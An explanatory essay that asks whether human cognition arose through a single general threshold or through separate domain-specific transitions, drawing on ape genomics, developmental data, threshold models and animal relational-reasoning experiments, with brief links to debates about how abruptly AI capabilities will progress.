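# Whether cognition has one general threshold or many domain-specific transitions

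## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Chimpanzees and bonobos are the closest living relatives of humans. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) estimates that their lineage split from ours between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. The gorilla line had branched off more than four million years earlier, so chimpanzees are more closely related to humans than to gorillas. In West Africa, chimpanzees crack nuts with stones, and *First GIS Analysis of Modern Stone Tools Used by Wild Chimpanzees* describes the species as having the largest and most complex set of tools apart from humans. Humans have larger brains with the same main parts, and have developed writing, mathematics, law and spacecraft.

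Psychologists and anthropologists disagree about how modern human cognition arose. One explanation is that human ancestors crossed a single threshold, perhaps language or symbolic thought, that raised every mental ability at once. Other explanations are that several abilities changed separately, that general mental capacity grew gradually, or that people drew on a growing store of culture.

Live Science's *Do humans and chimps really share nearly 99% of their DNA?* explains that the familiar 99% figure covers only the stretches of the two genomes that line up, where about one letter in 100 differs. The review *Differences between human and chimpanzee genomes and their implications in gene expression* puts single-letter differences at 1.23% of human DNA and larger insertions and deletions at about 3%. When Yoo and colleagues compared complete ape genomes, between 12.5% and 27.3% of a genome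 had no simple one-to-one match, partly because repetitive DNA is hard to align. This stricter method also finds differences of up to 9% among chimpanzees themselves, so its higher figures don't mean that chimpanzees are more distant relatives of humans. Most of the differences between the species lie outside the genes that code for proteins. Some of that DNA controls when and where genes switch on, so a small change there can have a large effect on the animal. The percentage is therefore a poor guide to how much the two species' minds should differ.

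The dispute matters for forecasts of AI. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, reports the argument that artificial general intelligence might arrive with a jump because human intelligence seems to have done so. A large enough jump could give one developer a decisive lead and leave everyone else little time to react. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who expects no such jump. He thinks AI capable of raising economic output by half should come before AI capable of doubling it, probably by years. Forecasts also depend on whether abilities improve together. If they do, a model that suddenly improves at mathematics has probably improved at persuasion too, but if they don't, each ability needs its own tests and its own forecast.

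### Kind, degree and domain

Two minds differ *in kind* when one has a mechanism the other lacks, and *in degree* when both have the mechanism but one has more of it. For example, bats have a mechanism for echolocation that dogs lack, whereas dogs and humans both have a sense of smell, though dogs' is far better.

Charles Darwin, in *The Descent of Man*, held that the mental faculties of humans and lower animals "do not differ in kind, although immensely in degree". In the second edition (1874), he used two insects to show that an enormous mental difference can still be one of degree. The female scale insect attaches herself to a plant when young, sucks its sap, lays her eggs and never moves again. Worker ants build, keep aphids for food, make roads and go to war. Darwin judged the mental difference between these insects to be greater than that between humans and the highest mammals, yet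 nobody proposed to put the insects in separate classes.

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, took the other side, arguing that biological continuity masks "an equally profound discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds". They located the break in how closely each kind of mind can approximate a physical symbol system, a machine that stores symbols and combines them by rules that depend on their structure. But how closely a mind approximates such a system is a matter of degree. Writers on both sides use "discontinuity" for both a very wide gap and a missing mechanism, and only a missing mechanism is a difference in kind in the sense used here.

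The two are hard to tell apart by experiment because an animal can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the mechanism. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (Colombo and Scarf, 2020) describes a case that misled researchers for years. An animal sees a shape, such as a circle, and then two more, and earns a reward for choosing the one that matches the first. The experimenter then switches to new stimuli. If the animal has grasped the concept "same", it keeps choosing correctly, but if it has only memorised the displays, it has to learn the task again. Monkeys kept choosing correctly and pigeons mostly did not, so it looked as if monkeys had a concept of sameness that pigeons lacked.

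The pigeons' performance depended on two details of the training. Two stimuli give only four possible displays, few enough for a bird to memorise, while three give twelve. Pigeons also tend to treat the whole display as one picture unless they have to attend to the sample first. When experimenters trained pigeons with three stimuli and made them peck the sample twenty times before the choices appeared, the birds did as well as the monkeys. Colombo and Scarf compare only non-human animals, but when a chimpanzee fails a task that a child passes, the failure may also reflect the training rather than a lack of ability.

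A difference in degree can also look like a difference in kind even when the test is sound. An animal must be able to hold four items in memory to recognise the repeating pattern ABAB, so one that can hold only three will fail. This is a *threshold effect*, in which a small change in an underlying quantity produces a large change in results.

A *domain* is a class of problems, such as number, tools or other minds, that may have its own mechanisms and its own rate of progress. The two sides disagree partly over whether the human mind is divided this way.

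### When a change counts as abrupt

AI Impacts has a fairly exact measure of abruptness in technology. It defines a *discontinuity* as an advance that takes some measure of progress substantially above what its past trend would predict, and sizes it by the years of earlier progress that would have produced the same gain. In 2007, for example, the ratings of chess programs jumped by slightly more than five years' worth of progress. Large discontinuities are uncommon. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists ten events worth more than a century of earlier progress on at least one measure, and 53 smaller or less certain ones. Applying the measure still requires a judgment about how to extend the old trend. The method also excludes cases in which a measure rises from zero for the first time, because otherwise the first scooter of a given make would count as infinitely many years of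 progress. If no animal had used grammar before humans, there was no earlier trend in grammar, and the method can apply only to something broader that already existed, such as success in communicating.

Even with a good measure, whether a change looks abrupt depends on how often researchers observe it. Adolph, Robinson and colleagues (2008), in *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?*, asked the parents of eleven infants to record every day which of 32 motor skills, such as sitting, crawling and standing, they had seen. This produced 261 usable records, each of one skill in one child. The skill appeared in a single step in only 15.7% of them. In the rest, it switched between present and absent 13 times on average and 72 times at most. For example, one infant stood every day after first standing, while another switched between standing and not standing 21 times.

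The researchers then removed observations from the babies' records to simulate less frequent visits. With one visit a week, about half of the fluctuating records looked like clean steps, and with one visit a month, 92.7% of all the records did.

Parents and doctors who measure a child's height every few months see a smooth curve, but daily measurements, in work that Adolph and colleagues review, show an infant growing as much as 1.65 centimetres in one day and then not at all for days or weeks. Sparse observation makes changes in a quantity such as height look smooth, but it makes changes in a yes-or-no record look abrupt. Much of the archaeological evidence about the mind is yes-or-no (a site has beads or it does not), with gaps of thousands of years between sites, so the gaps may account for some of its apparent suddenness.

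Mistakes of this sort can lead researchers to develop theories about changes that did not happen. Psychologists long believed that children switch suddenly from slow to fast word learning at about 18 months, when they know about 50 words, and several proposed that a deep mental change caused the switch. A later analysis found that for most children, a smoothly accelerating curve fits the data better than a sudden switch.

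Whether a change looks sudden also depends on the span of time considered. A mental change that took 50,000 years would fill less than one per cent of the period since the human and chimpanzee lines split, so it would look sudden on a chart of that period. But it would have lasted about two thousand generations, and nobody alive at the time would have noticed it.

### Two questions, four answers

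Whether a cognitive change is sudden and whether it is general are separate questions, though discussions of the human mind often treat them as one. Either an abrupt or a gradual change can affect most domains or only one.

| Combination | Example | Observation that would count for it |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt and general (a *general threshold*) | Human ancestors acquire symbols, and soon count, plan, make tools and read one another's intentions far better | Abilities with little in common rise together, shortly after one identifiable change |
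| Abrupt, in one domain (a *domain-specific transition*) | A child who has ignored the past tense starts to mark it, and counts no better than before | One ability jumps while the rest keep to their old course; jumps in different domains have different dates |
| Gradual and general | Memory and speed of learning grow slightly over many generations, and every skill that draws on them improves | Abilities climb slowly and in step, and intermediate species succeed partly at every kind of task |
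| Gradual, in one domain | A child recalls more and more sums from memory, and draws no better than before | Each ability climbs at its own pace, and progress in one is a poor guide to progress in another |

The two rows about children are based on findings that Adolph and colleagues cite: an abrupt shift to marking the past tense and a steady rise in the use of recall for addition. To keep the example simple, we assume that the other skills do not change.

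Theories do not always fit neatly into one row. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, use "silver bullet" for theories that trace human thought to one special adaptation, such as grammar, imitation or an understanding of other minds. Such a theory starts with a change in one domain and claims effects in all of them, so it belongs in the first row only if the gain spreads quickly. Cantlon and Piantadosi doubt that it would, because a mechanism built for language is unlikely to suit mathematics or logic, and even less likely to suit social reasoning or tool use. Defenders of any silver bullet theory therefore have to show how a gain in one domain reaches the others.

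Cantlon and Piantadosi reject both the view that a single adaptation explains human abilities and the "patchwork" view that many separate adaptations do. They argue that a patchwork theory predicts very little because anyone can add another adaptation for each ability after the fact. That is right about a patchwork assembled in hindsight, but evidence that the abilities arose together would refute a patchwork that gives each change its own date.

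Their own proposal, which belongs in the third row, is that information capacity grew in human ancestors through ordinary genetic change. Information capacity is how much information a mind can store and pass between its parts per unit of time. They draw three predictions from this: other species should have some success even at supposedly human tasks, species should differ measurably on basic tests of memory and learning, and small increases in capacity should sometimes bring large, qualitative changes in behaviour. Because the third prediction allows a gradual cause to have abrupt results, a claim of abruptness has to specify which of the two it describes. Cumulative culture, which is knowledge built up over generations beyond what one individual could invent, can follow the same gradual and general course, but the growth is in what a group knows and hands on.

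The natural test for generality is whether unrelated abilities rise together, but it is easy to misapply. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but this pattern across people need not match the pattern of change within one person. *Beyond Structure and Change* (2026) compared the two patterns in four studies of intellectual development and found that they matched only in part. Sparse observation can also make separate changes look simultaneous. Two skills that arrive three weeks apart will often seem to arrive together if the observer checks once a month, and two inventions made a thousand years apart may fall in the same layer of a cave. Even a true simultaneous rise could have an outside cause, such as schooling, that acts on several separate mechanisms at once.

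### The missing relatives

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that no longer exists, and the chimpanzee line has had as long to change as the human one. Some of the present difference between them may therefore have arisen in the chimpanzee line, so human ancestors may have differed from living chimpanzees. Darwin warned against supposing that the early ancestors of humans closely resembled any living ape or monkey.

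The species that once stood between humans and the higher apes are also extinct. Darwin attributed such gaps to the extinction of many forms. He observed that other insects, by contrast, fill the range between the ant and the scale insect.

In a 2008 reply to Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, the psychologist Thomas Suddendorf pointed out that the width of a gap between species depends on which species survive on either side of it. Some 40,000 years ago, when Neanderthals were still alive, the gap between humans and the next cleverest animal would have been much smaller. Great apes can do things that other primates cannot, and all of them are at risk of extinction. If they die out, our great-grandchildren will have only monkeys to compare themselves with, and the gap will have widened without any change in cognition. Suddendorf concluded that explaining today's gap means, in large part, explaining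 why the other human species died out and ours did not. *Darwin's triumph* (2008), by Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, limits its claim to modern humans and all other *living* species, so evidence that Neanderthals were clever would not refute it.

Suddendorf's point about extinction explains why no intermediate minds are alive today, but not how fast human abilities developed or whether they developed together. Mental ability could have risen evenly for six million years, or it could have stayed near the level of an ape until the last hundred thousand years and then risen sharply. If only the last species in the line survived, its comparison with a living chimpanzee would be the same in both cases. An intermediate relative also need not have had intermediate abilities. Neanderthals narrow the gap only to the extent that their abilities exceeded those of living apes, and the evidence for those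 abilities comes from what they left in the ground.

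## How a gradual change can have an abrupt effect

Even if human abilities did rise sharply at some point in the last six million years, the cause could have been gradual, as long as it had a threshold effect. These effects can arise when a task has many steps, when people copy skills from one another, when a process reinforces itself, or when a pattern is too long to remember. These mechanisms differ in how many abilities they would raise at once.

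### Tasks with many steps

Many tasks fail if any one step fails. Someone making a stone-tipped spear has to find suitable stone, shape it, cut a shaft and bind the two together, and a mistake at any stage can ruin the spear. If a task has *k* steps, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of completing the task is *p* to the power *k*.

| Success rate on each step | Task of 5 steps | Task of 20 steps | Task of 100 steps |
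|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | almost 0% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

On the 20-step task, success stays below 1% until the learner gets about 79% of steps right, and it passes 50% when the learner gets about 97% right. Anyone who counted only finished spears would see almost none for most of the learner's progress, and then a rapid rise. Part of the dispute over how to score AI models depends on this arithmetic.

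The calculation also works in reverse, giving the length of task that a learner can complete half the time. This is about 7 steps at 90% accuracy per step, 14 at 95% and 69 at 99%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a study of language models, uses this relation to argue that the length of task a model can finish can still grow rapidly as gains in accuracy shrink.

The formula assumes that steps are independent and equally reliable, but in practice they often aren't. In *h1* (2025), a model trained on single school-level mathematics problems solved 87% of them. If it had been equally reliable on each problem in a chain, it would have solved 57% of chains of four, but it solved only 7%. Solving long chains evidently requires an ability beyond skill at each step, and training on chains improved that ability.

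The evidence from AI agents is harder to interpret. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent has a roughly constant chance of failing for each minute that the task would take a human. This is what we would expect if the task were a long chain of subtasks. Ord later concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could also produce a falling rate. Agents fail early on the hard tasks, so mostly easy ones remain, and the average failure rate falls even if the rate within each task is constant.

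Long tasks exist in every domain, so this mechanism could produce a general threshold if the same per-step accuracy determined success in all of them. If accuracy at toolmaking and accuracy at reasoning improve separately, each domain has its own jump. Even with a single shared accuracy, the jumps can come at different times, because longer tasks require higher accuracy. The chance of success passes 50% at a per-step accuracy of 87% for a 5-step task, 97% for a 20-step task and 99.3% for a 100-step task. Someone who watched all three would see three transitions and might wrongly infer three separate causes.

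### Skills passed from person to person

If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p* and then serves as the model for the next learner, the first failure comes on average at copy 1/(1 − *p*). That is the tenth copy at 90% accuracy and the twentieth at 95%, so a gain of five percentage points doubles the expected length of the chain.

The blog post *Continuing the takeoffs debate* uses this example to suggest that culture abruptly becomes more useful as a species makes fewer copying errors. It credits the idea to Lewis and Laland's *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (2012), but the model in that paper is more complicated and its threshold arises differently.

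Lewis and Laland simulated a group that starts with two of the ten skills that someone could invent from scratch. At each step, the group invents a skill, combines two, modifies one or loses one. The rate of loss stands in for the accuracy of copying, since poorly copied skills disappear sooner. After 5,000 steps, groups had built up a cumulative culture only if losses made up at most half of all events. The build-up was limited at exactly half and far larger at 40%.

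The effect is abrupt mostly because almost every event that is not a loss adds a skill. At a 60% loss rate, a group's skills dwindle towards none. At 40%, the group gains about one skill for every five events, or up to a thousand over the simulation. Lewis and Laland tested loss rates ten percentage points apart, so their results do not show how steep the change is between 50% and 40%. They also varied the four rates independently to check that the effect did not simply come from greater creativity, and loss still mattered most. But they knew of no data on how accurately any species copies, so the model cannot be used to determine which side of the threshold chimpanzees or early humans fall on.

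An earlier paper, *One cultural parent makes no culture* (Enquist, Strimling and colleagues, 2010), linked accurate copying to long-lived skills. It began with a population in which everyone learns a skill from one randomly chosen person. The share of people with the skill is multiplied by the copying accuracy, *p*, in each generation. At 90% accuracy, 12% of the original share remains after 20 generations, the same figure as for the 20-step task.

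When learners have several people to learn from, a skill can last indefinitely if the number of those people multiplied by the accuracy of learning, *p*, exceeds 1. With two people to learn from, accuracy must therefore exceed 50%. At 45% the skill dies out, at 55% it settles at about a third of the population, and at 60% at more than half. In finite populations every skill eventually dies out by chance, but a small rise in accuracy can still change skills "from being short lived to virtually immortal".

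Enquist and colleagues also judged that copying with 90% accuracy is rare in humans and rarer still in other animals. The step from 90% to 95% may therefore matter less than the number of people a learner can watch. Claidière and Sperber argue in *Imitation explains the propagation, not the stability of animal culture* (2009) that imitation can spread a behaviour but is not accurate enough to keep it stable across generations. If they are right, a theory that relies on copying has to explain what else keeps traditions stable.

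Better copying would preserve songs, recipes and tools, so it could affect many domains. However, it changes what a group retains rather than how well any one member thinks. A person who grew up alone would gain nothing from it, and skills that most people can work out for themselves would survive without it.

### Reactions that sustain themselves

When a skill is rare, it spreads only if each person who has it passes it to more than one other, on average. A nuclear chain reaction depends on the same condition. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, use this comparison in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. The multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons each neutron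 leads to. Adding a little uranium moves this factor smoothly from just below 1 to just above it, without changing how neutrons split nuclei.

A small difference in the multiplication factor has a large effect only after many rounds. If each round multiplies the number of neutrons by 0.99, 1,000 neutrons fall to about 370 after 100 rounds and probably to none after 1,000. If the factor is 1.01, they increase to about 2,700 after 100 rounds and 21 million after 1,000.

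How long this takes depends on the length of a round. In a nuclear explosion, a round lasts a tiny fraction of a second. If the number of people using a skill grew by 1% each human generation, it would take about 70 generations, or more than 1,700 years, to double.

The approach to the threshold can also be detected. As the factor approaches 1, the average chain started by one neutron grows from 2 neutrons at a factor of 0.5 to 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. Someone measuring the chains would see them lengthen well before the reaction became self-sustaining, but someone recording only explosions would have no warning.

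Yudkowsky and Soares think that humans crossed at least one threshold of some kind. They point out that our brains are built like a chimpanzee's but are three or four times larger, and that the growth came in small steps. Fission shows that small steps can have a huge effect, but it doesn't show that they had one in human brains. Physicists know what multiplies in a reactor, and a theory of the mind has to identify an equivalent. It could be skills that pass between people, or AI systems that build better AI systems, but a larger brain does not by itself produce a still larger one.

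Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know what the human threshold was, but they suggest communication, abstract concepts, or a mixture of factors that each had to be good enough. A mixture would work like a task with many steps, and whichever factor became good enough last would look like the sole cause. A self-sustaining process would produce a general threshold only if it multiplied something useful in most domains. For example, the spread of one way of cracking nuts would not improve arithmetic.

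### Patterns too long to remember

A learner that can hold only three items cannot detect the pattern ABAB, because A, AB and ABA give no evidence that a pair is repeating. Room for a fourth item lets the learner find the rule and apply it to new material, such as CDCD. Cantlon and Piantadosi use this example to support their information-capacity theory.

They also tested the idea with a computer model that searches for the shortest program that produces a given sequence. For example, the sequence *abbabbabb* is *abb* repeated three times. For very short sequences, no program is shorter than the sequence itself, so the learner can do no better than memorise it. Shorter programs became available only when memory could hold more than four or five items. The exact number depends on the model's built-in operations, since a learner that started with a single command for "repeat the pair" would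 need less evidence.

After enough exposure, a learner with a smaller memory could still predict ABABAB by remembering only the last letter, because B always follows A and A always follows B. But it would miss the more abstract rule that also covers CDCD.

Cantlon and Piantadosi also cite a theorem about computers. A *Turing machine* is a mathematical model of a computer that follows fixed rules and has an unlimited tape on which to write and erase symbols. *Space Bounded Computations* (Ranjan, Chang and Hartmanis, 1989) describes a version that reads its input from one tape and does its calculations on another. Its memory is the amount of the second tape it uses.

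The machine must decide whether a string of symbols belongs to a given set. The set is a *regular language* if a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no working tape can do this for strings of any length. Strings that repeat AB form a regular language because the machine only needs to store the last symbol. Strings with some number of As followed by the same number of Bs, such as AAABBB, do not, because the machine has to count the As and there is no upper limit on how many there are.

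According to the theorem, a machine recognises only regular languages if its memory grows more slowly than log log *n*, the logarithm of the logarithm of the input's length. This quantity grows very slowly. In base 2, it is 4 for an input of 65,536 symbols and reaches 8 only when the input's length has 78 digits. Once memory grows as fast as log log *n*, the machine can recognise some non-regular languages. Cantlon and Piantadosi conclude that a small increase in memory can produce a qualitatively different ability.

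This is weaker support than it seems when applied to brains. Ranjan and colleagues explain that a machine that stays far enough below the log log *n* bound can use only a bounded amount of memory. The theorem therefore separates memory that stops growing from memory that keeps growing with the input, however slowly. Every brain has a fixed limit, so by this standard a mind that holds three items and one that holds seven are both on the regular side.

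Crossing the bound would not produce anything like human grammar either. Checking for equal numbers of As and Bs takes memory that grows as log *n*, which is 16 rather than 4 for the 65,536-symbol input. *Tight bounds for the space complexity of nonregular language recognition* (2011) gives the same log *n* minimum for every non-regular language if an ordinary machine reads its input only once, from start to finish, much as a listener hears a sentence.

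In *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory*, Fitch and Friederici (2012) accept that proofs about infinite sets do not strictly apply to finite brains, but still find the theory useful. A model with a small working memory can handle one clause inside another but fails when there are several levels, as people do. They also warn against treating the theory's classes of language as a scale of difficulty. The Manhattan phone book is a regular language because it is a finite list, yet nobody could memorise it. The boundary of the regular languages also does not neatly separate humans from monkeys, since baboons learned a non-regular type of pattern in *Baboons (Papio papio) Process a Context-Free but Not a Context-Sensitive Grammar*.

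Of the four mechanisms, memory is the best candidate for a general threshold in an individual mind, because patterns that span several items occur in grammar, toolmaking and social life. But some patterns take more memory to recognize than others. Recognizing ABAB requires holding four items in memory, and ABCABC requires six, so steady growth in memory would bring a series of gains at different times. Similarly, the space hierarchy theorem shows that computers can solve more problems as their memory is allowed to grow faster with the size of the input, and this continues well beyond the first threshold.

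### The same jump from two causes

The same abrupt improvement can come from a new mechanism or from more of an old one, so the jump alone does not prove that a new mechanism appeared. Suppose making a spear takes 20 steps, all of which must go right. Someone who gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the spear 12% of the time. If practice raises that rate to 99%, they will complete it 82% of the time.

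Suppose instead that their skill at each step stays at 90%, but they learn to notice a failed step and try it once more. Only one step in a hundred now fails twice, so they again finish 82% of their spears. The first learner improved an existing ability, while the second gained a new one, correcting errors. Because both finish the same number of spears, someone would have to watch them work to tell which change had taken place.

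## Reasoning about relations and symbols as the human difference

Researchers who study animal minds face the same problem as someone comparing the two spear makers, because an animal can reach the right answer without using a human's method. *Darwin's mistake* is the fullest attempt to show from animal experiments that humans have a mechanism every other living species lacks. It reviews work on similarity, rules, space, social rank, causes and other minds, and finds throughout that animals learn about relations they can perceive, such as one object being larger than another, but only humans reason about relations between relations. Preschool children, for example, understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse. This is *relational reasoning*, which depends on how things are related rather than on what they look like.

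### What a symbol system can do

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli describe the human advantage by comparison with a *physical symbol system*, an idea the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed in the 1970s. To represent "John loves Mary", such a system stores John, Mary and loving as separate symbols, which stay the same when they combine. It also keeps the roles of lover and loved separate from the people who fill them, so it can swap John and Mary to represent "Mary loves John". Its rules apply to the form of a statement, whatever the content. For any transitive relation, such as "taller than" or "heavier than", it can conclude that the relation holds between A and C if it holds between A and B and between B and C.

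Penn and colleagues do not think that any brain literally works this way, but they credit animals with some of these features. A scrub-jay can update its memory of one hidden piece of food without disturbing its memories of thousands of others, so those memories must be separate units. An animal that can represent A as dominant over B can also represent B as dominant over A, so it can combine the units in more than one way. But Penn and colleagues find no evidence that animals represent roles. An animal may recognise mothers by their sex and how they treat infants, while a person can also define a mother by her place in a family tree, and so work out that a grandmother is the mother of a parent.

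Penn and colleagues explain the difference with the *relational reinterpretation hypothesis*, according to which human ancestors kept the system that other animals use for perceived relations and evolved a second one on top of it. The second system redescribes those relations in terms of roles and structure. Penn and colleagues consider it necessary but not sufficient for language, understanding other minds and reasoning about hidden causes.

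### Matching AA to BB

Much of the evidence about similarity comes from two tests. In the *same-different task*, an animal sees two pictures and makes one response if they match and another if they don't. Parrots, dolphins, baboons and pigeons have all learned to do this. In the *relational match-to-sample task*, the animal sees a sample pair of identical pictures, AA, and chooses between the pairs BB and CD. Neither choice contains A, so the animal can't choose by looking for a picture it saw in the sample. BB is correct because its two pictures match each other, as the two in the sample do. On other trials the sample is a pair of different pictures, EF, and the correct choice is GH rather than JJ.

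The psychologist David Premack regarded relational matching as a simple form of analogy. Penn and colleagues disagree, because an animal could pass the test without comparing relations. It could judge how varied each display looks and follow a rule such as "if the sample has little variety, choose the display with little variety".

*Entropy* is a standard measure of variety in information theory. It is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all the kinds of icon in a display, where *p* is each kind's share of the display. Entropy is 0 for 16 identical icons and 4 for 16 different ones. If eight icons are identical and the other eight all differ, it is 2.5.

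Mixed displays like this last one help reveal which method an animal uses. Wasserman, Fagot and Young (2001), in *Same-different conceptualization by baboons (Papio papio)*, trained six baboons to make one response to 16 identical icons and another to 16 different ones, then showed them mixtures. The baboons were sensitive to the degree of variety, and entropy described their choices better than several other measures. The degree of variety has some influence on people too, but most people sharply distinguish displays with no variety from displays with any.

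The same researchers, Fagot, Wasserman and Young, also tested relational matching in *Discriminating the relation between relations* (2001). They taught two baboons to match displays of 16 icons, and the baboons transferred the skill to new pictures. Two adult humans learned the same task. When the researchers cut the sample from 16 icons to 2, the humans did about as well as before. So did the baboons when the two icons were the same, but they fell to chance when the icons were different.

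Entropy can explain why only one kind of trial became harder. Identical icons have an entropy of 0 whether there are 16 or two, but the entropy of an all-different sample fell from 4 with 16 icons to 1 with two, making it harder to tell from 0. An animal that was comparing relations would have had no obvious reason to do worse on the "different" trials. But the experiment tested just two animals and two people, and Fagot and colleagues concluded only that entropy detection may underlie judgments of same and different, and that additional processes may be at work in humans.

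Later work found monkeys that did not depend on entropy in this way. In a 2008 commentary on *Darwin's mistake*, Roger Thompson and Timothy Flemming described rhesus monkeys that learned to tell same from different with displays of six icons. When the experimenters gradually reduced the displays to two icons, the monkeys' scores did not fall on either same or different trials. *Baboons, like humans, solve analogy by categorical abstraction of relations* (2013) gave both species a relational matching task that could be solved by entropy or by categorical abstraction, and concluded that both used categorical abstraction. It also cites three studies from 2011 in which monkeys matched relations between relations.

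These results weaken part of the 2008 case, which contrasted the sharp line humans draw between same and different with the performance of all other species. In their reply to the commentaries, Penn and colleagues accepted that a categorical grasp of perceptual sameness is not unique to humans. But the results do not answer their more basic objection. Relational matching cannot show that any animal reasons about roles, because sameness has no distinct roles. If A is the same as B, then B is the same as A, whereas swapping the names in "John loves Mary" changes who loves whom. With pairs, "different" and "entropy above zero" also describe the same displays, so an animal would make the same choices under either rule.

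### Tokens for "same" and "different"

Some chimpanzees pass the two-picture version of relational matching, and experience with symbols seems to help them. In 1997, Thompson and two colleagues tested five chimpanzees. Four had learned to use tokens, either for "same" and "different" or for numbers, and only those four passed.

Thompson and Flemming suggest how a token could enable a chimpanzee to match one relation to another. Suppose the chimpanzee has learned to associate a triangle with any pair of identical items. AA and BB then both remind it of the triangle, so it only has to notice that one triangle is like another. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe a similar effect in children, who succeed at relational tasks before the age of four only if someone gives them a word for the relation.

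Symbols would be a strong candidate for a general threshold if tokens alone could give an ape access to relations between relations, but results from other animals complicate that case. Rhesus monkeys learned to choose a circle for matching pairs and a triangle for the rest, yet they failed relational matching over thousands of trials. Three orangutans and a gorilla passed a two-picture version without symbol training. Corvids, the family that includes crows, have passed relational matching tasks based on shape, colour or size. Cantlon and Piantadosi report that apes succeed more readily than corvids, and attribute this graded pattern to differences in general capacity.

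Thompson and Flemming also argue against the entropy explanation by pointing to the monkeys' failure. If judging variety were enough to pass, monkeys that can tell same pairs from different ones should pass. Penn and colleagues answer that relational matching may require more processing power, or a finer sensitivity to variety, than some species have. That may be right, but the same argument applies to their own evidence. An ape that fails a test of reasoning about roles may have the necessary mechanism but too little processing power to use it.

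The best claim for full analogy in an animal concerns Sarah, a chimpanzee with long training in using plastic tokens. In 1981, Gillan, Premack and Woodruff reported that she could judge whether two shapes differed in the same way as two others. For example, a large and a small blue triangle differ in the same way as a large and a small yellow crescent. She also seemed to understand that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener.

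Sarah's success with shapes had a simpler explanation. Premack and two colleagues retested her with more carefully designed problems and found that she was counting how many features changed. She treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and shading, because each involved two changes. Counting does not explain her result with the padlock and key, but by 2008 nobody had repeated that result with Sarah or any other animal, so Penn and colleagues gave it little weight.

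### The same limit in other domains

*Darwin's mistake* finds similar failures in tasks that have little to do with matching pictures. In one test of causal understanding, an animal uses a stick to push food out of a transparent tube with a trap in the middle. Only one of four capuchin monkeys learned to push the food away from the trap, after about 90 attempts. Experimenters then turned the tube so the trap pointed upwards and could no longer catch anything, but the monkey kept avoiding it. Three of seven chimpanzees solved the original task as adults, but none of the seven distinguished the working trap from the harmless one. Three-year-old children solve the original task within a few attempts.

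In a test of spatial reasoning, seven chimpanzees watched an experimenter hide a miniature drink can in a scale model and then looked for a real can in the full-sized space. Six beat chance when each hiding place resembled its miniature. In a later version, all the hiding places looked identical, so the chimpanzees could only go by position, and just two of the seven succeeded. Because the four positions never changed, even those two could have memorised which place in the model matched which full-sized one.

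The social evidence comes from wild baboons, whose females inherit rank through their families. Researchers played recorded calls that mimicked a low-ranking female defeating a higher-ranking one. Listeners looked longer when the two came from different families than when they were relatives, which the researchers took as evidence that baboons combine kinship and rank into one hierarchy. Penn and colleagues point out that the distance in rank between the two females made no difference. A listener with the whole hierarchy in mind should have been most surprised when a female near the bottom defeated one near the top.

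They argue that separate adaptations in each domain would probably not leave such a uniform pattern, and that a shared system for relational reasoning, which they call a "supermodule", would explain it more simply. If they are right, the human difference is general, because one system serves language, tool use and social life.

The philosophers Michael Tetzlaff and Peter Carruthers deny that there is a uniform pattern to explain. They argue that understanding other minds means inferring hidden beliefs and desires from behaviour, while intuitive physics means inferring hidden forces such as gravity. Neither, they say, consists of relating relations to each other, and both differ from working out that A is taller than C by comparing each with B. They think humans have several distinct learning mechanisms. Penn and colleagues reply that studies of children link relational reasoning to performance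 on tests about other minds, and that it is "wildly implausible" that only one species was lucky enough to evolve all of these mechanisms.

The argument from luck is weaker than it sounds because it treats the mechanisms as independent lucky events. One improvement could have made the next more useful, and the human line had about six million years to accumulate them. Relatives with only some of the mechanisms may have died out. The experimental failures are also less consistent than the argument requires. Cantlon and Piantadosi note that small changes to the trap tube let apes and corvids solve it about as well as children under five, so part of that gap came from the apparatus.

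### Why language and culture may not be enough

Penn and colleagues agree that language greatly strengthens relational reasoning, but they do not think that lacking language fully explains why animals fail these tests. Their best evidence is a man with brain damage who could neither produce nor understand sentences. He had lost words such as "belief" and "want", yet he still managed his family's finances and passed tests of causal reasoning and of understanding other minds. Conversely, some patients with frontotemporal dementia retain largely normal language but have trouble combining several relations at once.

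The man had learned language before he lost it, so it could have shaped his brain permanently. Penn and colleagues accept this possibility, but ask why language would reshape a human brain and no other. People have spent decades teaching symbols to apes, dolphins and parrots, sometimes raising them much like children. None of these animals has mastered a human grammar, and Penn and colleagues find no evidence that the training made them better at reasoning about hidden causes or other minds.

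Penn and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. The psychologist Louise Barrett suggested that much of the human advantage comes from diagrams and other external structures that people build and think with. Someone who can solve a logic problem by imagining a diagram may be able to do so only because people once drew such diagrams on paper. Penn and colleagues reply that this does not explain why only humans can make and use these aids. Both arguments show that human brains differ from other brains in some way that lets them benefit from language and culture, but that difference need not be a system for relational reasoning, since a better memory or faster learning could also make a brain more teachable.

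### Differences in degree that add up to a difference in kind

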